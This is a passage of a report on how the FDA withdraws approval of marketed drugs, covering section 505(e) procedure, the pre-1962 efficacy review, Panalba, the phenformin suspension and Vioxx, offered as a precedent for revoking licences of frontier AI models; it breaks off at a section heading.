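# Withdrawal of approved drugs as a precedent for revoking AI permissions

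## How the FDA takes an approved drug off the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and it has decades of experience in withdrawing that permission. A number of politicians, researchers and company heads want a similar agency for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The FDA's experience is relevant to whether such an agency could take back a model's licence if it later found the model unsafe.

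At a 2023 Senate hearing where OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified, senators and witnesses named the FDA as a possible template for an AI regulator, according to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, which called the plan a terrible idea. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* collects similar proposals, including one by Markus Anderljung and colleagues to require a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely and perhaps even to develop one. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that new models should be released only after they are proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think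 tank CSIS, reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back. The order that followed was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In October the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also endorsed an FDA-style approval system, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

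Most discussion of AI licensing concerns what a company should have to prove before release. A licensing system also needs a way to revoke licences, and for drugs that process is long.

### Approval and the grounds for ending it

Section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval for it is in effect. To get approval, a company (the sponsor) files its trial reports, a description of how it makes the drug, and its proposed label. The FDA must refuse if the tests do not show that the drug is safe under the conditions on that label, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that it works. *Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the US Code defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect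 its label claims. One good trial with confirmatory evidence can be enough. The sponsor must supply the evidence of both safety and effectiveness, so the FDA can refuse approval without showing that the drug is unsafe or ineffective.

An FDA approval has no end date and lasts until the sponsor asks the FDA to end it or the FDA starts proceedings. Prometrika's *What Is FDA's Authority to Revoke an Approval*, a consultancy's guide, contrasts this with the European Union, where an approval needs renewal after five years and a conditional approval needs a fresh assessment every year.

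Section 505(e) lists the grounds for withdrawing a drug's approval, and two of them concern safety. The FDA can withdraw approval if clinical experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe for the uses for which it was approved. It can also do so on a weaker ground, if new evidence, read together with the original file, leaves the drug "not shown to be safe". The weaker ground is important because it lets the FDA act on doubt without proving harm, as long as the doubt comes from new evidence.

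A separate ground covers drugs that do not work. The FDA again needs new information, and it must find that the whole record, old and new, now lacks substantial evidence that the drug has the effect stated on its label. The Act also requires withdrawal if the application contains any untrue statement of a material fact, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone and the drug is not dangerous.

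Under the Act, the government "shall" withdraw approval on these grounds, and on one about missing patent filings. It "may" withdraw approval if the sponsor fails to keep records or make reports, or leaves faults in manufacturing or labelling uncorrected after a warning. The duty to withdraw begins only once the government has found that a mandatory ground applies, after notice and the chance of a hearing, and section 505(e) sets no deadline for the FDA to follow up a suspicion or reach a conclusion.

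### From the first request to the court of appeals

Under the FDA's current rule, the eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, a case can begin with a private request. If the agency considers a problem serious enough for the drug to leave the market, it may tell the sponsor so and ask it to give up its right to a hearing, let the FDA withdraw the approval and voluntarily take the drug off the market.

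If the sponsor declines, the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), the part of the FDA that approves most drugs, brings the formal case. CDER's director issues a notice of opportunity for a hearing, a letter that proposes the withdrawal and gives the reasons and legal grounds. The FDA also publishes the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) extends the notice to every company that makes an identical, related or similar product, so one notice can cover a brand-name drug and all its generic copies.

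The sponsor has 30 days to request a hearing, with no extensions. If it misses the deadline, it waives the hearing and the FDA commissioner publishes a final order. If it requests a hearing, it has 60 days from the notice to file the studies it relies on, under rules that date from the FDA's 1985 *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*.

A request does not guarantee a hearing. The commissioner first applies a test, set out in the eCFR's *Formal Evidentiary Public Hearing*, that resembles the one courts use to dispose of a lawsuit without a trial. The sponsor must show a genuine and substantial issue of fact and point to specific, reliable evidence on it that, if it held up, would be enough to change the outcome. Disagreements about law or policy do not count. If the sponsor falls short, the commissioner can refuse the hearing and withdraw the approval based on the written submissions, and the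 sponsor can challenge that refusal in court. Refusing a hearing is the closest thing to a shortcut in the ordinary procedure, though the rule sets no deadline for the commissioner's ruling beyond "as soon as possible".

If the commissioner grants a hearing, it works much like a trial inside the agency. CDER becomes a party and argues for withdrawal. Different FDA lawyers represent CDER and advise the commissioner on the final decision. The commissioner, a delegate or an administrative law judge presides. CDER must file its factual documents on the issues, including those that hurt its case, before the notice of hearing is published, and the other participants normally have 60 days after the notice to file theirs. Witnesses testify under oath, largely in writing, with cross-examination where other means would not bring out the facts. The presiding officer then writes an initial decision,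 and the commissioner makes the agency's final decision.

The sponsor bears the burden of proof throughout, meaning it must produce the evidence and loses if that evidence falls short. A company that contests a withdrawal has to establish that its drug is safe and effective, just as it did when it first applied. On paper this gives the regulator a large advantage, but CDER still has to assemble new information and build a case on it first.

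The FDA must state its findings in the final order. The sponsor then has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals, which must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Here "substantial evidence" has its general legal meaning, a fairly forgiving standard of review, rather than its special meaning for drug trials. The order stays in effect during an appeal unless the court suspends it. If the facts later require it, the government must reinstate the approval.

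The drug normally stays on sale until the final order takes effect. Section 505 bans the sale of a drug only when no approval is in effect, and it lets the government end an approval only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A notice from CDER may frighten doctors or investors, but it doesn't change the company's right to sell the drug.

There are hardly any firm deadlines for withdrawing a drug, where delay keeps the company in the market, compared with refusing a new application, where delay keeps the company out. When the FDA proposes to refuse an application, the Act requires a hearing to start within 90 days after the 30-day period for requesting one, unless the two sides agree otherwise, and a decision to follow within 90 days of the date for final briefs. For a withdrawal, the FDA's rule requires only that the hearing begin "as soon as practicable".

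### Recalls, suspensions and milder measures

News reports often confuse withdrawal with other measures, most of which leave the approval in place. In a recall, a company takes back stock it has already shipped, often only the defective batches, but it keeps its approval and can continue shipping sound ones. Withdrawal makes further shipments illegal but does not in itself remove existing stock from pharmacies and homes, so a dangerous drug may well need both a withdrawal and a recall.

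A label change alters the terms of use, such as by adding a warning or dropping an approved use. Restricted distribution limits who may supply the drug, such as to hospitals or physicians with special training, or allows its use only with a specified medical procedure. A regulator who is unsure about a drug has good reason to try one of these before trying to withdraw it, because patients who benefit keep their access and the sponsor has less to contest. However, the Act lets the government withdraw or suspend an approval without waiting for the results, and without first ordering the sponsor to assess how well the drug's official risk-management plan has worked.

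Suspension temporarily halts a drug's approval while the withdrawal case goes on, and it is the only measure that takes effect before a hearing. The US health secretary, a cabinet member, can suspend an approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health", and the sponsor then gets an expedited hearing. The Act bars the secretary from delegating this power, so the FDA commissioner cannot use it. The secretary used it in 1977 for the diabetes drug phenformin.

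### Why most withdrawals are voluntary

Few drugs go through the whole procedure. Most withdrawals are formally voluntary, because the sponsor requests them or agrees when the FDA asks. Many have nothing to do with safety. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* mentions low margins, competition from better treatments, and companies replacing an old version of a product with a new one. The eCFR has a simple route for such cases, available only if none of the grounds for a contested withdrawal applies to the drug. The sponsor states in writing that it no longer markets the drug, which waives the hearing, and the FDA withdraws the approval without prejudice to a later application.

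When the FDA does have a safety concern, it uses the private request described above to offer the company a bargain. Instead of making a formal finding, the FDA publishes a notice that briefly summarizes its own reasons and the company's. The company avoids the cost of a hearing in which it would carry the burden of proof. It also avoids an official ruling that its drug is unsafe, which patients' lawyers could use. The FDA avoids a long case that it might lose, and the drug leaves the market sooner.

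The threat of an FDA order gives sponsors a reason to withdraw a drug voluntarily, but the threat is stronger in some cases than in others. A sponsor with modest sales, a failed trial and no new data can expect the commissioner to deny it a hearing, so it has little to gain by holding out. A sponsor with a profitable drug and an arguable reading of the evidence is in a much better position. It can keep selling the drug while the procedure continues, and the likely penalty for losing is the withdrawal that the FDA wanted in the first place. If this is right, voluntary withdrawal works worst for the drugs with the most users, where a mistake also does the most damage.

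When a company voluntarily stops selling a drug, the reason may still be safety or effectiveness, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires the FDA to determine whether it was. The agency must do so before it approves a generic copy, and also if approved copies already exist or if anyone petitions for an answer. If safety or effectiveness was the reason, the FDA removes the drug from the list of products that generic makers may copy and starts proceedings over the copies already approved. A company can stop selling a drug in a day, but it still holds the approval until the FDA formally withdraws it.

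### Accelerated approval and its separate exit

Some drugs for serious or life-threatening illnesses come to market on weaker evidence through accelerated approval, which the FDA set up in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). The FDA can approve these drugs on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as the shrinking of a tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer or feel better. The sponsor must also run a confirmatory trial to test whether the predicted benefit is real. Some of these predictions turn out wrong, and AgencyIQ notes that it is especially common for the FDA to want a drug off the market after an accelerated approval.

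The Code of Federal Regulations sets out a separate withdrawal route for these approvals under *Withdrawal procedures*. The FDA may withdraw approval if the confirmatory trial fails to verify the benefit, if the sponsor does not carry out the trial with due diligence, or if restrictions on the drug's use prove inadequate to keep patients safe. By contrast, section 505(e) requires new information that undermines the original case for the drug. The original case for these approvals was provisional, and a sponsor's failure to finish its trial is itself a ground for withdrawal.

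The hearing also differs from the ordinary kind in that it is a public hearing before the commissioner, with fewer of the procedures of a trial. But the 1992 rule still required the hearing to come before the withdrawal, so a sponsor that contested the withdrawal could keep selling a drug whose confirmatory trial had failed. Congress later revised the procedure in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023.

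## Two early cases: the review of pre-1962 drugs and the suspension of phenformin

In 1962 Congress gave the US government two new ways to end a drug's approval. The FDA could withdraw approval for lack of evidence that the drug worked, and the health secretary could suspend approval immediately if the drug posed an imminent hazard. The first power led to an FDA review of thousands of older drugs, which is still not quite finished in 2026. The secretary used the second to take phenformin, a diabetes drug, off general sale six months after a consumer group petitioned against it.

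### An effectiveness test for drugs already on sale

Under the 1938 Act, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but generally not that it worked. Its application took effect automatically unless the agency objected. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of severe birth defects around the world, Congress amended the Act in 1962 to require substantial evidence of effectiveness, both for new drugs and for those that had entered the market since 1938.

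Without a transition, the new test could have made much of the drug market illegal immediately, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973). Congress therefore treated the old applications as approved and gave companies at least two years to find evidence of effectiveness before the FDA could start withdrawing approvals. A company that did nothing kept its approval until the FDA brought a case against it.

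The FDA had many cases to bring. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the Supreme Court counted 9,457 applications that had taken effect between 1938 and 1962, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on sale. Thousands of copies were also on sale, many without an application of their own. A typical application ran to about 30 volumes, a stack 10 to 12 feet high.

The FDA did not have the staff to review the pre-1962 drugs itself, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to run the Drug Efficacy Study. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, 30 panels of six experts spent three years on it. They rated about 3,400 products, for some 16,000 uses, as effective, ineffective or somewhere in between. The panels found only about one product in eight effective for everything its maker claimed. The Supreme Court reported that 70% of the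 claims lacked substantial evidence, while the FDA's history puts 40% of the uses below "effective", perhaps because the two count the panels' middle ratings differently.

The panels only advised the FDA, which then had to turn their ratings into withdrawals. This took further analysis, some new trials, hearings and lawsuits. By 1984 the FDA had finished 98% of the programme and judged about a third of the drugs ineffective, which would be roughly 1,100 of the products the panels reviewed, not counting copies.

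The last 2% has taken more than 40 years so far. An FDA list from August 2006 still had 17 pending proceedings, as the lawyer Kurt Karst (2016) noted in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the FDA's current page on the programme, lists five. The latest final decision, on tablets that combine oestrogen and androgen hormones, came in May 2026 under a docket number from 1976. The FDA lets a drug stay on the market while its proceeding is open, so some companies have sold a product for about 50 years without a final ruling on whether it works. These are the slowest cases, and the 1984 figure is a fairer measure of the programme's speed, but even 1984 was 22 years after the law.

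### The fight over Panalba

The FDA's dispute with the Upjohn Company over Panalba shows how one popular product could hold up the process. Panalba was a capsule that combined tetracycline, an effective antibiotic, with a second antibiotic, novobiocin. The FDA had certified it as safe and effective in 1956, under a separate system for antibiotics. The expert panels concluded unanimously that such fixed mixtures worked no better than their components alone. Their white paper explaining these objections is listed among the appendixes to the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969).

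Novobiocin also made Panalba more dangerous than plain tetracycline. In *FDA and Panalba* (Science, 1969), Washington Post reporter Mintz quoted FDA commissioner Herbert Ley as expecting about one in five patients to have an allergic or similar reaction. Fewer patients suffered severe liver damage or blood disorders, and Upjohn had reported 12 deaths among users.

Upjohn told the courts that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed Panalba, and that Panalba and its sister products brought in more than $30 million a year, over 12% of its drug sales. In December 1968 the FDA proposed to stop certifying these products and gave the company 30 days to produce evidence. It then added 120 days, which Ley later called a mistake. Upjohn and another antibiotic maker used the time to solicit almost 3,500 letters of support from doctors, some in wording the companies had suggested. The FDA received ten letters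 supporting its position. The American Medical Association's journal refused to print the panels' white paper. The association earned almost half its income from drug advertisements in the journal.

In March 1969 an FDA inspector searched Upjohn's files and found controlled studies from 1960 and earlier that FDA rules had required the company to submit. In one of them, a double-blind trial in 50 people with pneumonia, Panalba did no better than tetracycline alone. Upjohn said that no valid conclusions could be drawn from the studies. On 1 May Ley told the company that he was ending certification and that it would have to recall its stock.

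Upjohn then went over his head. Its local congressman arranged a meeting with Robert Finch, the health secretary, and on 9 May Finch ordered the FDA to hold a hearing and leave Panalba on sale in the meantime. An hour later, an investigator for a House subcommittee happened to ask for the FDA's files. Finch withdrew the order that afternoon, once he knew the subcommittee would learn of his role. His defenders told Mintz that Upjohn had misled him into thinking the FDA had broken a promise to hold a hearing.

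The FDA published its order in May, and Upjohn sued in its home city of Kalamazoo. The judge held that the company had no automatic right to a hearing, but he barred the FDA from enforcing the order until 30 days after it had answered Upjohn's objections. The FDA issued its final order in September, then agreed to delay it while the Sixth Circuit considered the case. The court ruled for the FDA in *The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch* (1970). By then Panalba had stayed on sale for about 14 months after the FDA's first notice.

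Two of the court's holdings mattered for every other drug in the review. Upjohn had argued that the FDA could not withdraw Panalba because the law required new information and the FDA had none. The court held that the panels' reassessment counted as new information, even where the underlying data were old. Otherwise, a regulator that had approved a product under a weaker standard would have had to wait for new trials, which the company would have had little reason to run. The court also held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not, on their own, substantial evidence that a drug worked.

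### How the Supreme Court made mass withdrawal possible

Upjohn never got the trial-like hearing it wanted, because the Sixth Circuit agreed with the FDA that the company had no adequate studies to present. The industry still disputed whether the FDA could treat every company this way. In 1969 the agency had issued rules that defined an adequate and well-controlled trial and limited hearings to companies that could offer one. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware threw out the rules because the FDA had not given proper notice, and the agency reissued them in May 1970. The industry then sued again in the same court, in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970).

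The Supreme Court settled the question in June 1973, in four cases decided together. The main one concerned Lutrexin, which Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold for premature labour and threatened miscarriage. The FDA had told the company in the 1950s that its studies did not support all its claims, but the 1938 Act did not let the agency refuse the drug for that reason. When the review reached Lutrexin, the company sent the panel a list of publications, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It later sent more data to the FDA, which found the data inadequate, refused the company a hearing and withdrew the approval.

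The Court upheld the FDA's procedure. To win at a hearing, a company must present adequate and well-controlled trials, and the FDA's rules spelled out what such a trial needs, including a written plan, a sound way of selecting patients, a control group and steps against bias. If a company's papers contain no trial that meets those rules, testimony cannot change the result, and neither the Act nor the Constitution requires a hearing. The panels had also found thousands of claims inadequately supported, and the Court reasoned that the FDA could not have removed all the ineffective drugs if it had to hold a hearing automatically for each one.

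The Court similarly concluded that the FDA could settle the status of a drug and all its copies in one proceeding, as long as every manufacturer had a chance to be heard. Companies had argued that the FDA had to fight each manufacturer in court over whether its version counted as a new drug. "Only paralysis would result", the Court wrote, and a company whose copy came late in the queue would keep selling while its competitors were shut out.

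In the USV case, the Court rejected another attempt to avoid the review. USV sold capsules and syrups made from citrus peel extract for conditions ranging from bleeding to ulcerative colitis. The 1962 law exempted some old drugs that had never been under an FDA application, and USV argued that it had withdrawn its applications before the law passed. It cited a 1961 letter to the FDA and the fact that it had stopped filing reports. The Court refused to make the exemption depend on paperwork. Companies had filed 43 applications for this group of extracts, in various states of activity, and there was no reason to think any one product worked better than another.

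The FDA's power to skip a hearing had limits. A majority of the justices thought Hynson's evidence for Lutrexin was just good enough to earn one. A court reviewing the FDA's refusal to hold a hearing has to check that the agency described the company's studies accurately and that their faults conclusively disqualify them. An appeals court later stressed in *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration* that the FDA must hold the hearing if the rules are too vague for it to say with confidence that the company's submission falls short. So the FDA could move quickly only where it had first written down, in some detail, what evidence it would accept. It published its first such rules on the same day as the final Panalba order, almost seven years after the law passed.

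### When the licence arrives after the product

Much of the delay followed from the decision to treat every old drug as approved, which kept each one on sale until its own case ended. Congress could instead have ended the old approvals on a fixed date for any drug whose maker had not yet proved it effective. Companies would then have lost sales during any delay. But about two-thirds of the drugs turned out to work, and patients could have lost access to many of them while the FDA finished reviewing the evidence. Legislators writing a licensing law for frontier AI models would face the same choice about models already in use when it passed.

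A review of old products can also err in their favour. In a parallel review of over-the-counter medicines, a panel looked at 14 studies of oral phenylephrine, a decongestant. The manufacturer had paid for most of the studies, and only a few showed any benefit. According to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*, the panel still judged the drug safe and effective. The FDA announced plans to remove it from cold medicines only in November 2024, about 50 years later.

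### Phenformin, from first warnings to withdrawal

Phenformin was a pill for adults whose diabetes did not yet require insulin. It lowered their blood sugar, letting them follow a less strict diet and put off insulin injections. About 385,000 Americans were taking it in 1977, according to the medical wiki meddic. The wiki is a weak source, but its figure is consistent with the FDA's estimates of deaths. In some patients the drug caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it.

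The warnings came from several countries. Companies had stopped selling phenformin in Norway and Canada, and doctors in Finland, Sweden, New Zealand and Australia had reported cases. *Epidemiology of adverse drug reactions to phenformin and metformin* (Bergman, Boman and Wiholm, 1978) found that phenformin and a related drug, metformin, made up 0.6% of all the drug reactions that doctors in Sweden reported from 1965 to 1977 but 6% of the fatal ones. Phenformin accounted for all of those deaths.

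Most of the American dates below come from *Forsham v. Califano* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1977). The date of the final withdrawal comes from an FDA list in the Federal Register (1998).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 1976 | An FDA advisory committee votes unanimously for removal |
| January 1977 | Manufacturers' labels change, in the hope of fewer cases |
| 22 April 1977 | The Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitions the health secretary to suspend the drug |
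| 6 May 1977 | The FDA's Bureau of Drugs, the forerunner of CDER, opens an ordinary withdrawal case |
| 13 May 1977 | The FDA holds a public hearing on the petition |
| 25 July 1977 | Secretary Joseph Califano suspends the approvals and gives general sales 90 days to end |
| 21 October 1977 | The court refuses to block the suspension |
| 23 October 1977 | General sales end |
| 15 November 1978 | The FDA withdraws the approvals |

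The FDA had its committee's advice for six months before it opened a case. It opened the case two weeks after the petition, and the suspension came about three months after the petition. When Califano signed the order, the government expected the ordinary case to take another six to twelve months, during which up to 700 people might die. It took almost 16 more months, so his estimate of the deaths from waiting was, if anything, too low.

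### The test for an imminent hazard

The FDA's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Imminent hazard to the public health*, covers a danger that both needs immediate correction to prevent injury and should not continue during a hearing. The government can act before the final injury happens.

Califano turned this into five questions. How severe was the harm that phenformin could do before the ordinary case ended? How likely was that harm? What would happen to current patients if they suddenly lost the drug, given the other treatments available? Was the ordinary case likely to end in withdrawal? Could some other measure protect the public? Under this test, the slowness of the ordinary procedure is an argument for suspension, since a longer case leaves more time for harm.

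The FDA estimated that phenformin caused between 0.25 and 4 cases of lactic acidosis a year for every 1,000 users, which meant 4 to 60 deaths a month. Even the low estimate was about five times the death rate of other widely used drugs known to kill some patients despite proper use. Califano judged that new labels would not reduce the drug's use fast enough.

Seven doctors and six of their patients sued to stop the suspension. They argued that Congress had meant the power only for emergencies, as a 1962 Senate report had said. They also pointed out that much of the evidence was old, and argued that a danger known for years could not be imminent. Judge Corcoran rejected both arguments. Drawing on pesticide cases, he held that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely during the ordinary proceedings, even if there was no crisis. Old data could support the finding because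 the FDA said it had worked out the size of the risk only after re-examining them that spring. He also held that the secretary's choice was not arbitrary just because respectable scientists disagreed.

The doctors also objected to the 90-day phase-out and to a plan to keep supplying the few patients whose benefit outweighed their risk. They argued that the power to suspend a drug immediately did not allow the secretary to withdraw it gradually. The judge replied that the Act says the secretary "may" suspend a drug immediately, and he thought it reasonable to give most patients time to change treatment. At the FDA's estimated rate, 90 days of unchanged use would have caused between 12 and 180 deaths, though there would have been fewer if doctors switched their patients early.

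This was a ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that the doctors were unlikely to win. The judge also denied the government's request for judgment without a trial, because the two sides still disagreed about important facts, and he left open the possibility that the FDA's death estimates would prove unfounded. But phenformin did not return to the US market. Two decades later, *Lactic acidosis induced by phenformin is still a public health problem* (Enia, Garozzo and Zoccali, 1997) reported that the drug was still causing lactic acidosis in Italy, while American journals had only sporadic reports of cases, in patients who had been prescribed the drug abroad.

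### Why the emergency power is so rare

The court noted in 1977 that no secretary had used the power before. Phenformin appears to be the only drug for which a secretary has ever used it.

The Health Research Group tried again in the mid-1980s, with a petition against the arthritis drugs phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone. According to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*, the FDA estimated their death rate from two blood disorders at 16 per million users. Secretary Margaret Heckler compared that with 60 to 1,000 per million for phenformin, whose suspension, the only one so far, had become a benchmark, and with about 20 for penicillin. She concluded that the drugs were not an imminent hazard and asked for stronger labels. Her decision took seven months, more than twice as long as Califano's.

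The ban on delegation is another obstacle, because the secretary must answer personally to patients, doctors and Congress for a suspension. The Panalba case showed how easily a large company could get a meeting with the secretary. A single finding also has high stakes, because under the eCFR's *Suspension of approval of an abbreviated new drug application*, suspending the original drug now extends to its generic copies.

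The main reason, though, is probably that sponsors usually withdraw their drugs before the government acts. The FDA's 1998 list includes more than a dozen drugs that their makers took off the market for safety reasons after phenformin. The arthritis drug Oraflex was withdrawn in 1982 after fatal cases of jaundice, and the painkiller Zomax in 1983 after fatal allergic-type reactions. It is hard to say how much the threat of suspension contributed, since these companies also faced bad publicity and lawsuits. Once a company has stopped selling a drug, the government has little need to hurry to revoke its approval. The maker of Selacryn, a blood-pressure drug that damaged the liver, took it off the market in January 1980, and the FDA did not formally withdraw the approval until May 1996.

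## Vioxx: a dangerous drug the regulator did not order off the market

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) is probably the best-known drug that a company withdrew before the government acted. Merck stopped selling it worldwide on 30 September 2004, after one of its own trials found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots. About two million patients were taking it at the time, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a hearing held seven weeks after the withdrawal. The FDA had had evidence of a possible heart risk for more than four years but never proposed withdrawing its approval.

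### Approval with a question left open

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as naproxen and ibuprofen, block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, while blocking COX-1 causes most of the stomach damage. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cited estimates that this damage led to more than 100,000 hospital admissions and 16,500 deaths a year in the United States. Vioxx (rofecoxib) selectively blocked COX-2, so Merck hoped it would work as well as the older drugs and cause fewer ulcers.

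The same selectivity raised a worry about the heart. COX-1 helps platelets form clots, while COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which works against clotting. A drug that blocked COX-2 and left COX-1 alone might therefore make clots more likely. The FDA gave Vioxx a six-month priority review and approved it in May 1999. Merck's application covered about 5,000 patients and showed no excess of heart attacks, but an FDA reviewer wrote that the agency needed a larger database to answer the question.

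At the 2004 hearing, Senator John Breaux asked how the FDA could approve a drug while one of its own scientists was asking whether it caused heart attacks. Sandra Kweder, the acting director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, replied that open safety questions are normal at approval because trials miss many side effects. When Breaux said that the FDA had never asked for a trial designed to test the heart risk, Kweder answered that any large trial would pick up heart attacks and strokes. So the FDA was relying on trials that Merck was running for other reasons.

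### What VIGOR found

Merck had started one of these trials, VIGOR, a few months before the approval. The investigators randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to either Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months to compare damage to the stomach and upper gut. Patients on Vioxx had fewer confirmed events, at 2.1 per 100 patients per year against 4.5 on naproxen. But 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients.

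The paper described this as a lower rate with naproxen, rather than a higher rate with Vioxx. It also left out three heart attacks, all among patients on Vioxx. *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), gave the full count as 20 heart attacks on Vioxx against 4 on naproxen. The published percentages reflected 17 against 4. A memo that emerged in litigation indicated that at least two of the authors knew about the missing cases four and a half months before publication. The omission misled doctors who read the journal, but it doesn't explain the FDA's slowness, since the agency itself made the updated data public in 2001.

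On the full count, the Vioxx group had 16 more heart attacks than the naproxen group. It also had 21 fewer of the most serious stomach events, such as perforations and major bleeding (16 against 37). Death rates were similar, at 0.5% with Vioxx and 0.4% with naproxen. A regulator who blamed Vioxx for every extra heart attack would still have had to weigh them against the serious stomach events it prevented.

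Merck attributed the difference in VIGOR to naproxen, which it said protected the heart in the way aspirin does. The VIGOR paper had suggested this explanation, as the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts, but the trial had no placebo group that could test it. In an editorial, Drazen (2005) wrote that the difference could have come from harm by Vioxx, protection by naproxen, or chance. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told the Senate that leaving people with painful arthritis on a placebo for long would have been unethical. He also pointed to two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems, which had found no difference in cardiovascular events between Vioxx and placebo.

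There were good reasons to doubt the naproxen theory. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) compared its Vioxx patients with 23,407 people given placebos in prevention trials. The heart attack rates were 0.74% a year on Vioxx and 0.52% on placebo. The difference was statistically significant, but the VIGOR patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart disease, so the two groups were not really comparable. Mukherjee and colleagues asked for caution and further trials.

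The VIGOR result also might not have applied to most users, because patients on Vioxx took 50 mg a day, twice the maximum the FDA had approved for long-term use. And with only 24 heart attacks in all, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.7 to 20.

### Twenty-two months to change a label

Merck learned the first VIGOR results in March 2000, announced them in a news release, and gave them to the FDA in June. An FDA advisory committee discussed them in February 2001, but the label did not change until 11 April 2002. Kweder told the Senate that such changes normally took several months at most, and that the FDA had used the time to collect more data from Merck. The Senate committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, said Merck had marketed the drug aggressively throughout, while doctors and patients were largely unaware of the risk.

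Vioxx's new label put the heart data under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings", and advised against taking the 50 mg dose for more than five days. According to David Graham, an FDA drug safety scientist, the label did not change how often doctors prescribed high doses.

The law caused part of the delay. The FDA could insist on a label's wording before it approved a drug, but after approval it had little power to give orders short of proposing withdrawal. It could not order a company to add a warning to the label or run a new safety trial. Outside special cases such as accelerated approval, it also could not restrict who prescribed or dispensed the drug. It had to negotiate with the company, and if the company refused, the FDA could go to court over a misleading label or begin the long process of withdrawal. Kweder testified that the FDA had required both the label change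 and Merck's long-term trials, but she also described Merck as setting up studies "with our encouragement", which is closer to the legal position.

Merck had little reason to hurry. Vioxx sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003, or almost $7 million a day.

### The placebo trial

The APPROVe trial ended the argument about naproxen. Merck was testing whether three years of Vioxx would keep bowel polyps from growing back. After VIGOR, the company had discussed with the FDA a plan to analyse cardiovascular events in three large placebo-controlled trials, including APPROVe. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported the results.

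| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | 2,586 who had had bowel polyps removed |
| Daily dose of Vioxx | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Comparison | Naproxen | Placebo |
| Length | Median follow-up of 9 months | Mean treatment of 2.4 years (Vioxx) and 2.6 years (placebo) |
| Heart attacks | 20 against 4, on the full count | 21 against 9 |
| Relative risk | 5.0 for heart attacks | 1.92 for all confirmed clotting events |
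| 95% confidence interval | 1.7 to 20 | 1.2 to 3.1 |

APPROVe was the smaller trial and found a smaller ratio, but its result was much harder to dispute. A placebo cannot protect the heart, so the extra events had to come from Vioxx or chance, and chance was an unlikely explanation (P=0.008). Ordinary patients also took the same dose for years. The absolute risk was still modest, with 46 confirmed clotting events on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, or about one extra event for every 140 people treated for a year.

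The length of the trial mattered as well. There were 22 events on Vioxx and 20 on placebo in the first 18 months, then 24 on Vioxx and 6 on placebo after that. If Merck had stopped at nine months, as in VIGOR, it would probably have seen no added risk. However, the investigators chose the 18-month split after the fact, and there were too few early events to show that the first 18 months were safe.

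The trial's safety monitoring board gave Merck the results on 24 September 2004. Merck telephoned the FDA on 27 September and stopped selling Vioxx on 30 September, though the FDA had not asked it to. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company believed it could have kept Vioxx on the market with a new label, but chose to withdraw it because patients had alternatives. According to the FDA scientist David Graham, senior managers at the agency had met on 22 September to discuss his study of Vioxx, and none of them thought a safety issue remained.

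### Whether anyone could have known sooner

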